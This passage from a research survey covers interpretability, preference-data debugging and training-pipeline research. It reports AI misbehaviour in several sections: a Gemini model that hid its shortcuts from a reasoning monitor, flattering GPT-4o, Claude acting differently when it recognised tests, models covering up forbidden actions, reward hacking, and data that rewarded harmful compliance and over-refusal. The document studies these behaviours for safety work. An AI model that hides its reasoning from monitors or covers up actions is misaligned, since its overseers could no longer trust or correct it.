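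The essay also re-examines the two examples that had made superposition convincing. In the first, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to Leiphone, Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape, because it also responds to foxes' pointed faces and V-shaped jets of water and is suppressed by round shapes. In the second, a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later layers to recover. Cammarata found that no later layer reads that combination. The supposed dog neurons seem to detect symmetrical things that face the camera, which include many cars.

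If a shortage of neurons causes superposition, removing neurons should increase it. Cammarata tested this by shrinking an early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network. By Leiphone's account, all ten were interpretable but covered more, and one neuron did the work of ten detectors for curves at different angles. This is a good test, although it may be a little easy for his theory to pass. Simple features like curves often occur together in photographs, so packing unrelated ones into the same neurons would probably cause more interference in an early layer than in a late one.

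Cammarata thinks most neurons that appear to have several functions acquired them through "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to respond to related inputs step by step. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think it had two unrelated functions.

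He extends the argument to current language models. His team counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, calling each a "pole". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, they estimate that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He warns that the figures depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. They also come from observing a trained model, so unlike the InceptionV1 experiment, they don't show that the architecture made the neurons clean.

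### Objections to the essay

Several researchers think the essay overreaches. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) collects some of their comments. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton could be right even if most neurons are readable, because knowing what each part responds to is much less than knowing how billions of connections produce an answer.

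Earlier evidence from InceptionV1 itself also counts against the essay. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find curve detectors that did not appear in any single neuron. These detectors filled gaps in the set of angles that the known neurons covered. The autoencoders also split some neurons with several functions into simpler features. Cammarata suspects that features like these are artefacts of the autoencoders. His own criterion, that a combination of neurons matters to the network only if later layers use it, could settle this.

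Another objection, raised by testingthewaters (2026) in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, is that a neuron may look simple because the text used to examine it is simple. This happened in the earlier BERT study, where narrow datasets made neurons appear to represent single concepts. The post suggests testing explanations on gibberish, on attempts to get around a model's safety training, and on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. An explanation should also predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would. The post is an argument rather than an experiment, but the tests are easy to run.

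#### How many neurons does a prediction need?

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed the essay with a technical paper on language models, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. In one test, they used a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. They kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the others to zero, which raised the loss by only 2.9%.

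inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated this on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each had to keep for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In ordinary transformers, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total.

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
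| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest.

The post also shows that architecture can make neurons look more selective than they are. Expert neurons seem very selective, but only on the tokens that the router sends them. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method sorted the tokens instead of the router, so much of their apparent selectivity comes from the sorting. The model that Tigges and colleagues tested may be different, because its router depends less on which token it receives.

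These results are evidence against the idea that a large model's predictions are simple to follow. They are weaker evidence on whether each neuron has a single function, since a large model might use many neurons that are all easy to interpret.

#### Superposition somewhere else

Some researchers accept that neurons are mostly readable but still believe in superposition. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both a password-cracking tool and the author of a gospel, and it adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. But facts were spread over many neurons, and the researchers usually had to change many of them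 to make the model get a fact wrong.

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) thinks that the compression happens in the residual stream, where far more information has to share the space, and that superposition in the neurons as well would cause too much interference.

Interference in the residual stream would still make a network hard to interpret. In the earlier example of features 120° apart, a unit that reads the first feature also picks up −0.5 times the second, even if the two are unrelated. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, study such accidental connections in a one-layer transformer. They point out that even a perfect list of features would not solve this problem, because the features still have to interact through the same narrow stream.

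The retrained InceptionV1 is good evidence that architecture affects how readable neurons are, and that the original model's messy last layer was not representative of networks in general. The evidence that language models lack superposition is much weaker.

### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Cammarata's improvements made the network easier to interpret as a side effect, but other researchers design networks with that goal. In an ordinary transformer, every neuron in an MLP takes input from every number in the residual stream, so even a simple computation can spread across thousands of connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* prevents this by forcing most weights to be zero. After each update, the training program keeps only the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.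 A matrix with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs would then have about 1,000 connections instead of a million, or one per output on average.

The models learned to predict Python code. One circuit, small enough to draw by hand, closes quoted text with the matching quotation mark, single or double. An early neuron detects a quotation mark, and another records which kind it is. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text.

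The drawback is that the sparse models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability, partly because current chips are built for dense matrices. For a fixed total size, removing more weights also makes predictions worse. The researchers therefore tried training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with linear "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. The sparse model might then help explain a model that people use.

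In July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* examined single weights. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models, including a 70-million-parameter Pythia model. A weight in an ordinary model is harder to explain because it may take part in many circuits and do something different in each.

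### Gradient routing

A developer might care more about knowing where a network stores one kind of knowledge than about reading the whole network. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to choose that location in advance. The network computes its outputs as usual, but a mask blocks some gradients so that chosen examples can change only chosen weights. This alters the learning rule rather than the architecture, though developers often add neurons to hold the routed knowledge.

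The earlier two-weight model, whose weights have to add up to 2, shows the effect. Ordinary training from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1). If we then delete *w*₂, the model predicts 1 instead of 2. If a mask blocks the gradient for *w*₁, training ends at (0, 2), and deleting *w*₂ reduces the prediction to 0.

In one experiment, researchers trained a network to compress and rebuild handwritten digits, routing 0 to 4 into one half of its compressed code and 5 to 9 into the other. A new decoder trained only on the half for 5 to 9 could not rebuild the digits from 0 to 4. The researchers also trained language models with routing, then deleted the part that held a chosen subject.

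Routing can work even when developers label only some of the relevant text. Once a region of the network has begun to learn a subject, it also responds to unlabelled text on that subject, so the learning from that text tends to happen there too. The researchers call this absorption. It could be an advantage over filtering, which lets through any document that the filter misses.

Igor Shilov and colleagues tested that in 2025 with a version of the method on a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They routed biology knowledge into a set of weights and then deleted those weights. For a given level of other knowledge, this removed more biology knowledge than filtering the articles did. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did after a standard method that suppresses knowledge in a trained model. General performance was slightly worse for the same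 amount of training, a much smaller penalty than that of weight-sparse models. Like filtering, the method probably suits bodies of facts better than traits such as dishonesty.

### Which effects come from architecture and which from data

Architecture has the clearest effects where it limits what a network can compute. One-layer transformers developed no induction heads until Olsson and colleagues changed how the attention keys worked. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, one-layer models never learned to add longer numbers. Architecture also affects where features form and how easy they are to read.

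For other behaviours, the data matter more than the architecture. Qin and colleagues got the same transformer to learn either a grammatical rule or a shortcut by changing what it was trained to copy. Similarly, when a picture has the shape of a cat and the texture of elephant skin, a standard ResNet-50 image classifier usually classifies it by texture. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues reversed this preference without changing the architecture, including the small convolutional filters that many people had assumed were to blame. They trained the network on images whose textures they had replaced with those of random paintings. When shape and texture disagreed, the share of its shape-or-texture decisions that matched the shape rose from 22% to 81%.

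The effects of architecture and data often depend on each other. When Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced the vision transformer in 2020, it did worse than comparable convolutional networks after training on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, but better after pretraining on 300 million. A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, so once it can detect an edge in one corner, it can detect that edge anywhere. A vision transformer has fewer assumptions about images built in and has to learn more of them from examples. Built-in assumptions help a lot when there is little data, but they matter less and can even hurt performance when there is enough.

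A more general reason is that the tangent kernel depends on the architecture as well as the inputs, so changing the architecture changes what a network learns from the same data. To measure this, researchers need to train each architecture on each dataset, preferably with several seeds. Cammarata's InceptionV1 experiment varies only the architecture. It uses ImageNet, where more than 100 of the 1,000 classes are dog breeds, and a different set of images might make the old architecture look tidier or the new one messier.

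## Tracing unwanted behaviour through a whole training pipeline

When a language model starts doing something its developers didn't intend, the cause could lie in the pretraining text, the fine-tuning demonstrations, the preference pairs or the rewards. Finding it usually takes several of the methods described so far. Investigators compare checkpoints to find the stage where the behaviour grew, then search that stage's data for examples that might explain it. They then change those examples and train again to see whether the behaviour goes away, because until they do, their explanation is plausible but untested.

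### Predicting what preference data will teach

The best-documented case concerns Dolci, a set of 259,922 preference pairs that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built for its Olmo 3 models. Ettinger and colleagues found that preference training needs a strong contrast between the two responses in a pair, and that using better models to write the responses did not help by itself. Part of Dolci therefore pairs a stronger model's response with a weaker model's. The two responses can also differ in length, formatting and willingness to comply, and training can reinforce any of these differences.

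Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tried to predict these side effects before preference training began. They work for an interpretability company, and Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a shorter account of the research, gives the method its name. It has five steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of the model as it is before preference training.
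2. Run both responses of every pair through the model and record which features are active in each. Group features that tend to be active together, because autoencoders often split one concept into many narrow features.
3. Sort the pairs into 512 topics by the features active in either response, ignoring which response the label prefers.
4. Score every pair on each group of features. A feature counts as 1 if it is active only in the preferred response, −1 if it is active only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. The score is the average over the group.
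5. For each topic, subtract the average score in the rest of the data from the average score within the topic.

Suppose a group of ten features represents refusals. In one pair on a given topic, six of them are active only in the rejected response and one only in the preferred response, so the pair scores (1 − 6)/10 = −0.5. If pairs on this topic average −0.4 and all other pairs average 0.05, the difference is −0.45, which predicts that training will make refusals rarer on this topic. Subtracting the average of the other pairs matters because preferred responses may be longer throughout the dataset, and longer responses activate more features.

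Another version of the method groups the prompts and identifies how the preferred and rejected responses differ within each group. It can separate data that reward refusing dangerous requests from data that reward refusing ordinary requests for advice.

To test the predictions, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Olmo's demonstrations, trained it on Dolci with direct preference optimisation, and compared its responses before and after preference training. The predictions for topics accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much the feature groups changed (R² = 0.9), and those for groups of prompts accounted for 58%. Many of the prompt groups made up only about 0.1% of the data, or roughly 260 pairs, so their effects were harder to detect.

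The match for topics was not guaranteed, because the squeezing effect can shift probability to responses that appear in neither half of a pair. But the test prompts came from Dolci itself, and the prediction and outcome were measured with the same kind of features. The result is therefore strong evidence about average shifts on familiar prompts, but weaker evidence about behaviour elsewhere. It also comes from a Llama model trained on Olmo's data, not from Olmo itself.

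### A rise in compliance with harmful requests

The method flagged groups of pairs in which the preferred response complied with an unsafe request and the rejected response refused. In one pair, the user asks the model to play a rogue AI in a fictional world without ethics and to find a dealer for an unnamed substance. Pairs like this could arise by accident if the stronger of two models complied where the weaker one refused, though this is a guess.

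As predicted, four models gave harmful responses to safety benchmarks more often after preference training. They included two Olmo models and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on Tulu 3, another of Ai2's datasets.

To find the responsible pairs, Bhalla and colleagues computed a refusal direction the same way as a persona vector, but from harmful and harmless prompts. They measured how far each response lay along this direction and ranked the pairs by how much more the rejected response resembled a refusal than the preferred one did. They then retrained the models without the top 5% of pairs, about 13,000 in Dolci.

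They also tried reward shaping, which keeps every pair but changes how much the model learns from it:

loss = −log σ(β × margin + λ × (refusal score of preferred response − refusal score of rejected response))

The margin is how far training has raised the preferred response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's, and β is a constant. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The strength of the push on a pair is proportional to 1 − σ(...). This expression equals 0.5 at the start of ordinary training, when the margin is zero.

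With λ = −2, a pair whose preferred response scores 2 lower on refusal gets an extra term of 4, and the push falls to 0.018. A pair whose preferred response scores 2 higher gets an extra term of −4, and the push rises to 0.982. Shaping therefore almost eliminates the effect of pairs that reward compliance and roughly doubles the effect of pairs that reward refusal.

The harmless requests in the table come from a benchmark of prompts that look like attempts to get around safety training but ask for nothing dangerous.

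| Model | Measure | Before preference training | After | After, without 5% of pairs | After, with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful responses | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% | 4.0% |
| | Harmless requests answered | 88.8% | 98.8% | 96.0% | 84.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Harmful responses | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| | Harmless requests answered | 89.6% | 98.0% | 93.2% | 80.4% |
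| Olmo 3.1 32B | Harmful responses | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| | Harmless requests answered | 90.0% | 100% | 97.6% | 96.4% |
| Tulu 3 70B | Harmful responses | 7.4% | 19.7% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| | Harmless requests answered | 88.4% | 97.6% | 94.0% | 85.6% |

The filtered runs are good evidence that the flagged pairs helped cause the harmful responses. These runs started from the same checkpoints and used the same recipe as ordinary preference training, and harmful responses fell in all four models. Most of the gain in general ability remained. In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, average accuracy on reasoning, science and mathematics tests rose from 58.8% to 69.8% with all the pairs and to 68.8% without the flagged ones.

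A run with a random 5% removed would have been a useful control, although such a small random cut is unlikely to halve the rate of harmful responses. The retraining also tested thousands of pairs together, so it doesn't measure what any one pair contributed, even though researchers can read that pair and see that it rewards compliance.

Goodfire describes the repaired training as better for both safety and performance, which is true of general accuracy, but reward shaping made three of the four models refuse more harmless requests than they had before preference training. Filtering was the better compromise, because every filtered model answered more harmless requests than before preference training without giving more harmful responses. The figures for the two smallest models make the fixes look slightly better than they are, because the researchers tried several strengths of each fix and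 reported the best. For the two larger models, they tried only one strength of each.

Adding a vector to the activations during training was less reliable. The vector is meant to supply a trait so that the weights don't have to learn it. When the team added it on the preferred responses while training the 70-billion-parameter model, 17.9% of the model's responses to harmful requests were still harmful. Adding it on the rejected responses instead reduced the figure to 8.8%, and the model still answered 98.8% of harmless requests. Bhalla and colleagues think the models in the first case learned to bypass the vector, because the refusal direction had less effect on them afterwards.

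Goodfire's earlier study, *Probe-based data attribution*, found a similar problem in OLMo 2. Researchers ranked the model's preference pairs in several ways, then either removed the top 30,000 or swapped their labels, and repeated the preference training. Ranking with a probe reduced harmful responses more than ranking by gradients or having a language model judge the pairs. But in Rosser and Lee's experiment with risky financial advice, having a language model read each example worked best. The best way to find bad examples probably depends on how obvious they are to a reader.

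### Behaviour that nobody had thought to test

Developers routinely test whether a model complies with harmful requests, so they could have found that problem without inspecting the data. They were much less likely to test for an odd genre of fan fiction that the method found in Dolci. In these stories, characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills nearby fish. The preferred response in these pairs wrote the scene in detail, and the rejected one politely declined. *Where do LLM values come from* points out that another way of predicting unintended behaviour from data works only if researchers already know what kind of behaviour to look for.

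The method also flagged three narrow behaviours. After preference training, the Llama model more often recognised which benchmark a description came from, invented web links when asked about sensitive topics, and praised users for nonsensical physics questions. Scores on general tests of flattery hardly changed, so those tests would have missed the physics problem. The table shows results before preference training, after it, and for the best of the attempted fixes, using 100 prompts for each behaviour.

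| Behaviour | Before | After | Best fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the right benchmark | 8% | 25% | 23% |
| Typical features of the fan-fiction genre (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 |
| Invented web links | 37 | 412 | 354 |
| Praise for physics questions (scale of 1 to 7) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 |

All four behaviours increased as predicted, but the fixes mostly failed. Removing the fan-fiction group, about 780 pairs, left the score at 3.91, slightly higher than with no fix. A keyword filter that removed about 260 pairs produced the score of 3.83 in the table. For the links, removing 9,732 pairs whose preferred response contained a web address undid only about 15% of the increase, although this was the only statistically reliable improvement of the four.

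The flagged pairs therefore predicted the fan fiction but weren't necessary for it. Bhalla and colleagues found a much larger group of similar stories in Olmo's fine-tuning data. They suggest that the model learned the genre there, and that preference pairs on related subjects then reinforced it. This is plausible, and researchers could test it by removing the stories from both the fine-tuning data and the preference data.

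The fixes worked better on a trait the team had planted. They rewrote about 5% of the fine-tuning answers and 5% of the preference pairs so that the good responses mentioned goblins, and the resulting model mentioned goblins in about half its answers to unrelated benchmark questions. Filtering out the relevant words, reward shaping, activation vectors and inoculation prompts all greatly reduced this. The researchers had built a goblin direction from separate examples beforehand, so the experiment shows that they could reduce a known trait but doesn't test whether they would have discovered it.

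Unlike goblins, most habits are hard to separate from the rest of an answer. For example, the team's attempts to reduce only bold text often made emoji, tables and other decoration rarer too. Flattery about physics similarly overlaps with politeness and with explaining physics. Goodfire plans to try rewriting the examples responsible for a habit instead of removing them. Engels and Nanda's results with Gemini give some reason to expect this to work better, since new answers stopped behaviours that deleting examples had not.

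### Tracing an ability to regions of the pretraining corpus

Pretraining data, unlike preference data, are too large to retrain on many times. In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) looked for the sources of Olmo 3 7B's social reasoning in its pretraining corpus without pretraining the model again. They call this capability provenance. Social reasoning includes working out how someone will feel after an argument. The same approach could be used to trace an unwanted behaviour.

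The corpus has about 1.26 billion distinct documents. The team divided the web pages and scanned documents by topic and format, with 24 of each, which gave 576 categories such as literature in question-and-answer form. They sampled up to 10,000 documents from each category, about 5.7 million in all, and used TrackStar to estimate how much each one influenced the model's answers on four benchmarks. They then averaged the scores within each category, because scores for single documents are too noisy to interpret.

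The benchmarks tested social reasoning, scientific reasoning, factual knowledge of social science and factual knowledge of science. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) reports that social reasoning depended more than the other three on literature, pages about social life, customer support and question-and-answer threads. The scientific benchmarks depended more on technical documentation and science writing, and the sources that mattered for social science knowledge were closer to these than to those for social reasoning.

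These profiles show the average influence of a document in each category, so a rare category can score highly while contributing little to the model overall. They also leave out the corpus's separate collections of code, mathematics, scientific papers and Wikipedia, which probably matter for scientific reasoning.

To test the results, the team used unlearning, which is further training that makes a model worse at predicting chosen text while trying to preserve its other abilities. Unlearning the most influential documents about literature damaged the model's social reasoning more than unlearning random documents on the same topic. The project's page, *Capabilibara* (2026), lists the damage from unlearning the flagged text as 1.60 percentage points. Matlin and colleagues used three random seeds for each condition and report that the difference from random documents was very unlikely to be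 due to chance.

This is causal evidence about the finished model, and Matlin and colleagues call it partial validation. It doesn't show that a model pretrained without those documents would have been worse at social reasoning, because other text might have taught the same skill. Unlearning can also damage an ability that the targeted text didn't teach, if that ability depends on the same weights. The comparison with random documents on the same topic reduces this concern but doesn't eliminate it.

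The team repeated the experiment on two other models with public training data. According to an abstract published by MATS, a research training programme, unlearning was selective in both, but the map of influential categories differed between model families. A developer therefore can't just copy Olmo's map when choosing data for a different model.

### Developers' accounts of their own models

Companies that keep their training data private sometimes explain publicly what went wrong in training. In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* described a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

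A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. Someone who monitored only the written reasoning would have greatly overestimated how much of the problem training had solved. Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The explanation is convincing because the change in training is known and the result is what such a penalty should encourage. But an accidental change is weaker evidence than a planned comparison. Repeating the run with and without the penalty, with everything else the same, would show how much of the change in behaviour the penalty caused.

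OpenAI's explanation of a flattering version of GPT-4o is less certain. In April 2025, the company released an update that made the model praise users excessively, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. It believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, and none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured flattery.

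People often prefer answers that agree with them, so this account is plausible. Withdrawing the update showed that something in it was responsible, but not which part. To find out, OpenAI would have to train versions that each leave out one change, and its report gives no results from such runs. Anthropic's retraining experiments on blackmail gave stronger evidence, although they tested remedies more directly than the original cause.

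### What open pipelines make possible

Outsiders cannot run these tests on a closed model. For example, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* says that post-training used vetted instructions, human preferences and examples of tool use, and that the company filtered its data for safety and quality. Outsiders can test the model's behaviour, but they cannot see which responses the preference data rewarded or retrain the model without some of those responses.

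Researchers who have only a model's weights can study its activations and fine-tune it further. But Matlin and colleagues point out that researchers can't trace the model's behaviour to training documents they don't have. The model families they name as open enough for this tracing are Olmo, Pythia and models trained on a public corpus called the Common Pile.

With Olmo, the Goodfire team could read both responses in every pair, restart from the official checkpoint and change only the preference training. Leon Bergen, one of the researchers, told Ai2 that this meant they "didn't have to guess" which part of the pipeline had caused an effect. Because the data is public, anyone can also check Goodfire's description of the fan-fiction pairs in Dolci, whereas outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account of what its users' ratings rewarded.

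Such studies can take a lot of compute, even with an open model. Matlin and colleagues' attribution took about 37,000 GPU-hours, although they sampled less than 1% of the documents and never repeated pretraining. Findings from open models also may not hold for closed ones. Harmful compliance rose in all four models that Bhalla and colleagues studied, so other developers have good reason to check their own preference data for the same kinds of pairs. But only a closed model's developer can test whether those pairs have the same effect there.

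## How research programmes combine the stages

Goodfire's researchers had to combine analysis of model internals and training data with retraining to trace harmful answers to particular preference pairs. Most research groups specialise more, and they differ in which part of training they study first, what they do next and what they count as success.

In October 2022, Marius Hobbhahn published an early agenda under the name "science of deep learning" on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. He proposed choosing a phenomenon in deep learning, stating a precise hypothesis about it and testing the hypothesis until it was clearly right or wrong. The hypothesis could concern single neurons, circuits, pretraining or fine-tuning, so interpretability was one tool among several. The agenda left open where to begin, and later programmes have begun in very different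 places.

### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues start from mathematics. They want a theory that derives the important properties of training from first principles. They call it learning mechanics, because it would describe how gradients move a network's weights much as mechanics describes how forces move objects. They think five kinds of research show that such a theory is emerging:

- networks simple enough to solve exactly, such as deep linear networks
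- limits that remove complications, such as infinitely wide layers
- simple laws found by measurement, such as scaling laws and the edge of stability
- theories of hyperparameters that separate their effects from the rest of training, such as μP
- behaviours that recur across different networks and tasks

Each of these has a counterpart in physics. For example, theorists simplify the tangent kernel by assuming infinitely wide layers, just as physicists simplify the study of gases by assuming infinitely many particles.

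The theory would deliberately leave out most details, because a complete description of a network would be, in Simon and colleagues' comparison, as useless as a map the size of the world. They want accurate predictions about typical networks rather than guarantees about the worst case, and they expect the theory to fail for many small or specially constructed networks. They would judge it by experiments, and eventually by whether it reduces hyperparameter tuning, helps developers design datasets and gives safety research a firmer basis.

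They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. Research on induction heads shows how the two fields could divide the work. Olsson and colleagues identified the parts of the circuit and tested what each does, as a biologist might study an organ. Muşat and colleagues calculated that, in a simplified transformer, the time the circuit takes to form grows with the square of the input length. Their calculation relied on the mechanistic description of the circuit, which by itself gives no reason to expect quadratic growth.

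So far, the programme has been most successful with quantities that describe a whole training run, such as loss, sharpness and the best learning rate. Scaling laws and μP already help developers plan large runs. But Simon and colleagues admit that developers still find most training methods by trial and error. The programme also has no comparable successes with traits such as honesty or flattery.

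### Predict, intervene, design

Biderman and colleagues start from the training run. They want to explain why training produces a behaviour, and they list three abilities that would show progress, each harder than the one before:

1. Predicting means forecasting a property of a model before training ends, and ideally before it begins.
2. Intervening means noticing that a run is heading somewhere undesirable and redirecting it.
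3. Designing means choosing the properties first, then building a training procedure that reliably produces them.

For memorisation, the three steps could be using partly trained checkpoints to forecast which passages a model will memorise, changing the data before the run ends, and planning from the start to put sensitive text early in training. Biderman and colleagues think memorisation research has made a lot of progress towards becoming a science, and that fairness research is further behind.

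They treat these abilities as signs of progress rather than as the goal, because a developer who tries enough recipes could find one that works without learning why it works. Anthropic's advice dataset is a partial example, since it made Claude behave much better but the experiment could not fully separate the reasons.

Biderman and colleagues judge explanations by criteria borrowed from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn. A good theory makes accurate predictions, is consistent with itself and with other theories, applies beyond the cases that inspired it, needs few assumptions and leads to new discoveries. Their example is Charles Darwin, who in 1862 examined an orchid with its nectar at the end of a tube nearly 30 centimetres long. He predicted that Madagascar had a moth with a tongue long enough to reach the nectar, and naturalists found the moth more than four decades later. Ren and Sutherland's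 work on the squeezing effect is a modest success of the same kind, because they used their theory to predict where the lost probability would go before they measured it.

Biderman and colleagues also ask researchers to decide openly which differences between models matter. Averaging over random seeds treats differences between seeds as noise, though some may need explaining. A study of models trained on text that is 90% English may describe how models learn English rather than language in general.

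### Developmental interpretability

Jesse Hoogland, Daniel Murfet and others proposed developmental interpretability in 2023. The name comes from developmental biology, which studies how an organism's structure forms. Researchers look for stages in a training run, often with the local learning coefficient, then work out which structures formed in each stage. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet reverse the process. They start from a structure and look for data that would produce it.

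In small models, the programme's measurements matched known stages of learning, and its changes to the data could prevent induction heads from forming or make them form early. Both results support the claim that the measurements track real structure. But at a billion parameters, Ji and colleagues found that their estimates contained little of the information that distinguishes the theory from ordinary curvature measurements.

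### Interpretability teams that start from a problem

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which once hoped to reverse-engineer whole networks, now starts from practical problems in making advanced AI safe. The team first chooses a goal it calls a North Star, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they recognise a test. It then chooses a proxy task, a measurable version of the goal that researchers can attempt on current models. They try the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop new ones only if those fail. The team also allows open-ended exploration, but tries to limit it to about two weeks before looking for a task that can test the findings.

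Their main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it often recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted an internal direction associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and it worked at least as well as features from sparse autoencoders, which had taken years of research to develop.

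The DeepMind team regrets studying those autoencoders in 2024 by measuring how accurately they rebuilt activations, without knowing how much accuracy would be useful. Tests on practical tasks taught the team more. For example, it had expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to do better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The team still finds autoencoders useful for discovering things that nobody thought to look for.

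Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team used to work mainly on a complete account of how networks compute, but now favours research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so monitors that read only text may miss more. Another is that Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so developers need to find the root causes of this behaviour.

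"Root cause" here can mean either what led the model to act as it did in the moment or why training produced a model that would act that way. Lindsey explains that these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in the situation influenced it. The team also wants to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. Lindsey reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

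The team has helped to produce a tool called the natural language autoencoder, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). One copy of a language model turns a vector of activations into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards accurate rebuilding. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the tool to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The training doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

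Goodfire sells interpretability tools and studies training data as well as model internals. According to Ai2, Goodfire's researchers think of a preference dataset as a program for the model that nobody can simply read and debug. They try to make such programs readable before training with a method called predictive data debugging. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes another tool, a set of probes that detect an internal signal when a model earns rewards by cheating. Such probes could help developers intervene during a training run, but a model might learn to hide the signal if developers penalised it. Google's Gemini 4 Argon report describes a similar effect on written reasoning, where an accidental penalty during training led the model to leave more of its shortcuts unmentioned.

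In November 2026, Goodfire got access to a closed developer's training process. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the details in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Depending on the project, assessors can see checkpoints, source code and training data, and talk to staff. Goodfire will monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some findings. Apollo will examine the claim that training did not encourage models to undermine their developers.

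Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reports that OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire, after OpenAI's own models caused security breaches. Contract work can still improve OpenAI's models. But if OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, outsiders will learn only what the two companies publish, whereas anyone can check the research on Olmo.

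| Programme | Starts from | Studies next | Judges success by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn's agenda | A precise hypothesis about a phenomenon | Whatever can test it | Whether the hypothesis is clearly true or false |
| Learning mechanics | Simplified networks and measured laws | Realistic networks | Accurate predictions from first principles |
| Training dynamics | Training runs | Data, seeds and circuits that might explain them | Prediction, intervention and design, with an explanation behind them |
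| Developmental interpretability | Stages of training | Structures that form in each stage, then data that control them | Agreement with known circuits, and control over new ones |
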